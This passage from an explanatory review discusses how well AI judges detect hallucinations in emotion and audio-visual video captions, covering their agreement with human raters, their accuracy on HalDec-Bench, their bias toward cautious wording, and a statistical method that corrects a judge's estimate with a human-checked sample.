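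GPT-4o's scores may also reflect the overall quality of the captions more than their hallucinations. In a single response, it scored each caption on matching the reference's cues, naming the right emotion, linking cues to the emotion, and avoiding hallucination. All four scores ranked the six models in the same order when EmotionLLaMA had no subtitles, whereas the raters' three questions produced three different orders. OLA often misjudges the emotion, which may have lowered its other scores, just as people's answers to questions on the same page can influence one another.

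The raters could be wrong about OLA too, either because they overlooked its errors or because EmotionLLaMA drew most of the votes. They also judged only a sample of the clips. Checking the claims in OLA's captions against the video would settle the question.

### How closely automatic judges match people

Researchers usually justify using an automatic judge by showing that it agrees with people. How strongly this agreement supports the judge depends on what the researchers compared and what the people could see.

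Cheng and colleagues built an automatic version of CapArena, their ranking of image captioning models. An AI judge compares a model's captions for 600 images with those of three other models, which costs about $4. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the human ranking.

A judge can rank models well even if it is often wrong about individual captions. Suppose people prefer model A's caption 70% of the time, and the judge gives the opposite answer at random in 30% of cases. The judge would then prefer model A in

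$$0.7\times 0.7+0.3\times 0.3=58\%$$

of comparisons. Over 600 images, that is enough to put model A ahead almost every time. Random mistakes mostly cancel out, but a consistent preference for one model's style does not. Cheng and colleagues found that some older automatic measures matched people fairly well on individual captions but ranked the models badly because of such biases.

EmoPrefer-Bench, which Lian and colleagues built from their human preference data, tests how well AI models predict which of two emotional descriptions people prefer. It includes only the 42% of pairs on which all three annotators agreed. Models would probably be less accurate on the full set, since the pairs that people disagreed about are likely to be harder to predict.

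Two studies from 2026 report closer agreement, but the people in them judged the captions from text. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score captions against reference captions of the sound and the picture. Two graduate students scored 200 captions in the same way, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.816 for sound and 0.732 for pictures. The students had no access to the videos, because the researchers wanted them to work under the same conditions as the model.

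This shows that the judge compares texts much as people do, but not that it can detect hallucinations. In one example from the judge's instructions, a caption describes the hum of a car engine and the wind outside, while the reference mentions only the engine. The example counts the wind as a hallucination and gives the caption 0.80 out of 1. If the wind is audible in the clip, the deduction is wrong, and students who read only the text would make the same mistake.

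In *Devils in Question Relay*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on clips whose soundtrack came from another video. They asked each model to describe either the sound or the picture, then used GPT-4.1 to score whether the caption stuck to the one requested. When people compared pairs of captions, GPT-4.1's scores favoured the same caption as they did (or a tie) in 89% of pairs about sound and 87% of pairs about the picture. People agreed with one another on 93% and 90% of these pairs, respectively.

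Zhang and colleagues report giving annotators the two captions, the same references as GPT-4.1, and whether the caption should describe the sound or the picture, but they do not list the clip. They also cut each caption to its first sentence. An agreement of 89% is impressive for this task, but it is little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 would find an invented frown in an 80-word description of a video.

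### Judges that can see the image

*HalDec-Bench*, by Saito and colleagues, is a harder test because both the automatic judges and the people who provided the correct answers looked at the image. Each judge scored how well a sentence matched its image. The researchers then calculated the probability that a correct sentence scored higher than an incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | ShareGPT's sentences | GPT-5's sentences | Gemini 3 Pro's sentences | Average for eight models |
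|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 75.8% | 54.2% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 69.8% | 60.4% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4o | 75.8% | 55.9% | 58.9% | 65.9% |

The judges did well on ShareGPT's errors but performed close to chance on Gemini 3 Pro's. None of the 21 judges exceeded 62.2% on Gemini 3 Pro's sentences, so the problem isn't only that Gemini 3 Pro may be poor at detecting its own errors. Newer models may judge better, but captions are also improving, and the errors that remain tend to be subtle.

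The judges also tended to accept sentences from the start of a caption, correct or not. This could help a model such as AVERE, which names the emotion first and then describes the cues, where hallucinations are more likely. A study that uses an automatic judge should therefore compare the judge's accuracy on early and late sentences.

False alarms become a bigger problem as captioning models improve. Suppose a judge catches 60% of incorrect sentences and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. At ShareGPT's error rate, about 68% of the flagged sentences would contain an error. At GPT-5's, only 29% would:

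$$\frac{0.065\times 0.6}{0.065\times 0.6+0.935\times 0.1}\approx 29\%$$

The judge would also flag 13% of GPT-5's sentences, twice the true error rate. Reporting the share of flagged sentences as an error rate could therefore make a good model look much worse than it is.

### A taste for cautious wording

Style influences automatic judges' assessments, just as it influences people's. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how changes in wording affected three judges. They used fixed rules to make 96 answers about images from an older model more cautious and wordy, for example by changing "there is" to "there appears to be". They also added an opening phrase about "the visual information in the image" and a closing sentence with no checkable content.

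| Judge | Average score: original | Average score: reworded | Flagged: original | Flagged: reworded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 54 of 96 | 51 of 96 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 60 of 96 | 59 of 96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 61 of 96 | 58 of 96 |

All three judges gave the reworded answers significantly higher scores. The number of answers they flagged as hallucinated fell by only one to three, which could easily be chance. The experiment made all the changes at once, so it can't separate the effect of the cautious wording from that of the extra sentence.

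Liang and colleagues describe the content of the answers as unchanged, but this is debatable. "There appears to be a dog" is a weaker claim than "there is a dog", so a judge could reasonably treat it as a smaller mistake if there is no dog. The opening phrase and the closing sentence don't provide a similar reason for leniency, so testing them separately would be useful.

The researchers also found signs of this preference in a large set of answers rated by GPT-4V. In pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many cautious expressions as the rejected ones. This could partly be because better models write more cautiously. But after a model was trained on preferences from automatic judges, it used 2.3 times as many cautious expressions as before.

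People may instead favor assertive wording. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers gave higher scores to answers that seemed assertive and missed more of the errors in them. Replacing people with an automatic judge could therefore swap one bias for another. This might partly explain why Qwen 2.5 Omni, whose caption for the smiling woman is full of "seems" and "maybe", came second when judged by GPT-4o but fourth when judged by the raters. Researchers can check for these biases by rewording a sample of captions to sound more or less assertive and scoring both versions.

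### Combining a judge with a human count

Researchers don't have to choose between a small human count and a large automatic one. They can have a judge check a large set of captions and have people check a separate random sample that the judge also checks. The sample shows how far off the judge is, and the researchers correct the large result by that amount:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=J_{\text{large}}+(H_{\text{sample}}-J_{\text{sample}})$$

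Suppose an automatic judge finds errors in 12% of 5,000 captions. In a sample of 400 of them, it finds errors in 11%, but people who watch the clips find errors in 19%. Adding that difference to the judge's overall rate gives an estimated hallucination rate of 12% + (19% − 11%) = 20%.

The correction removes the judge's average bias, as long as the human annotators are right and the sample comes from the same models and kinds of clip. Each captioning model needs its own sample, because a judge may overrate one model's captions and underrate another's.

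How much work the judge saves depends on how often it is wrong about individual captions. Suppose that in the sample of 400 it missed 40 captions with errors and wrongly flagged 8 accurate ones. The estimate would have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the human count alone. Running the judge on 5,000 captions would improve precision only about as much as having people check another 100. If it had missed 8 and wrongly flagged 8, the improvement would equal that from having people check almost 800 more.
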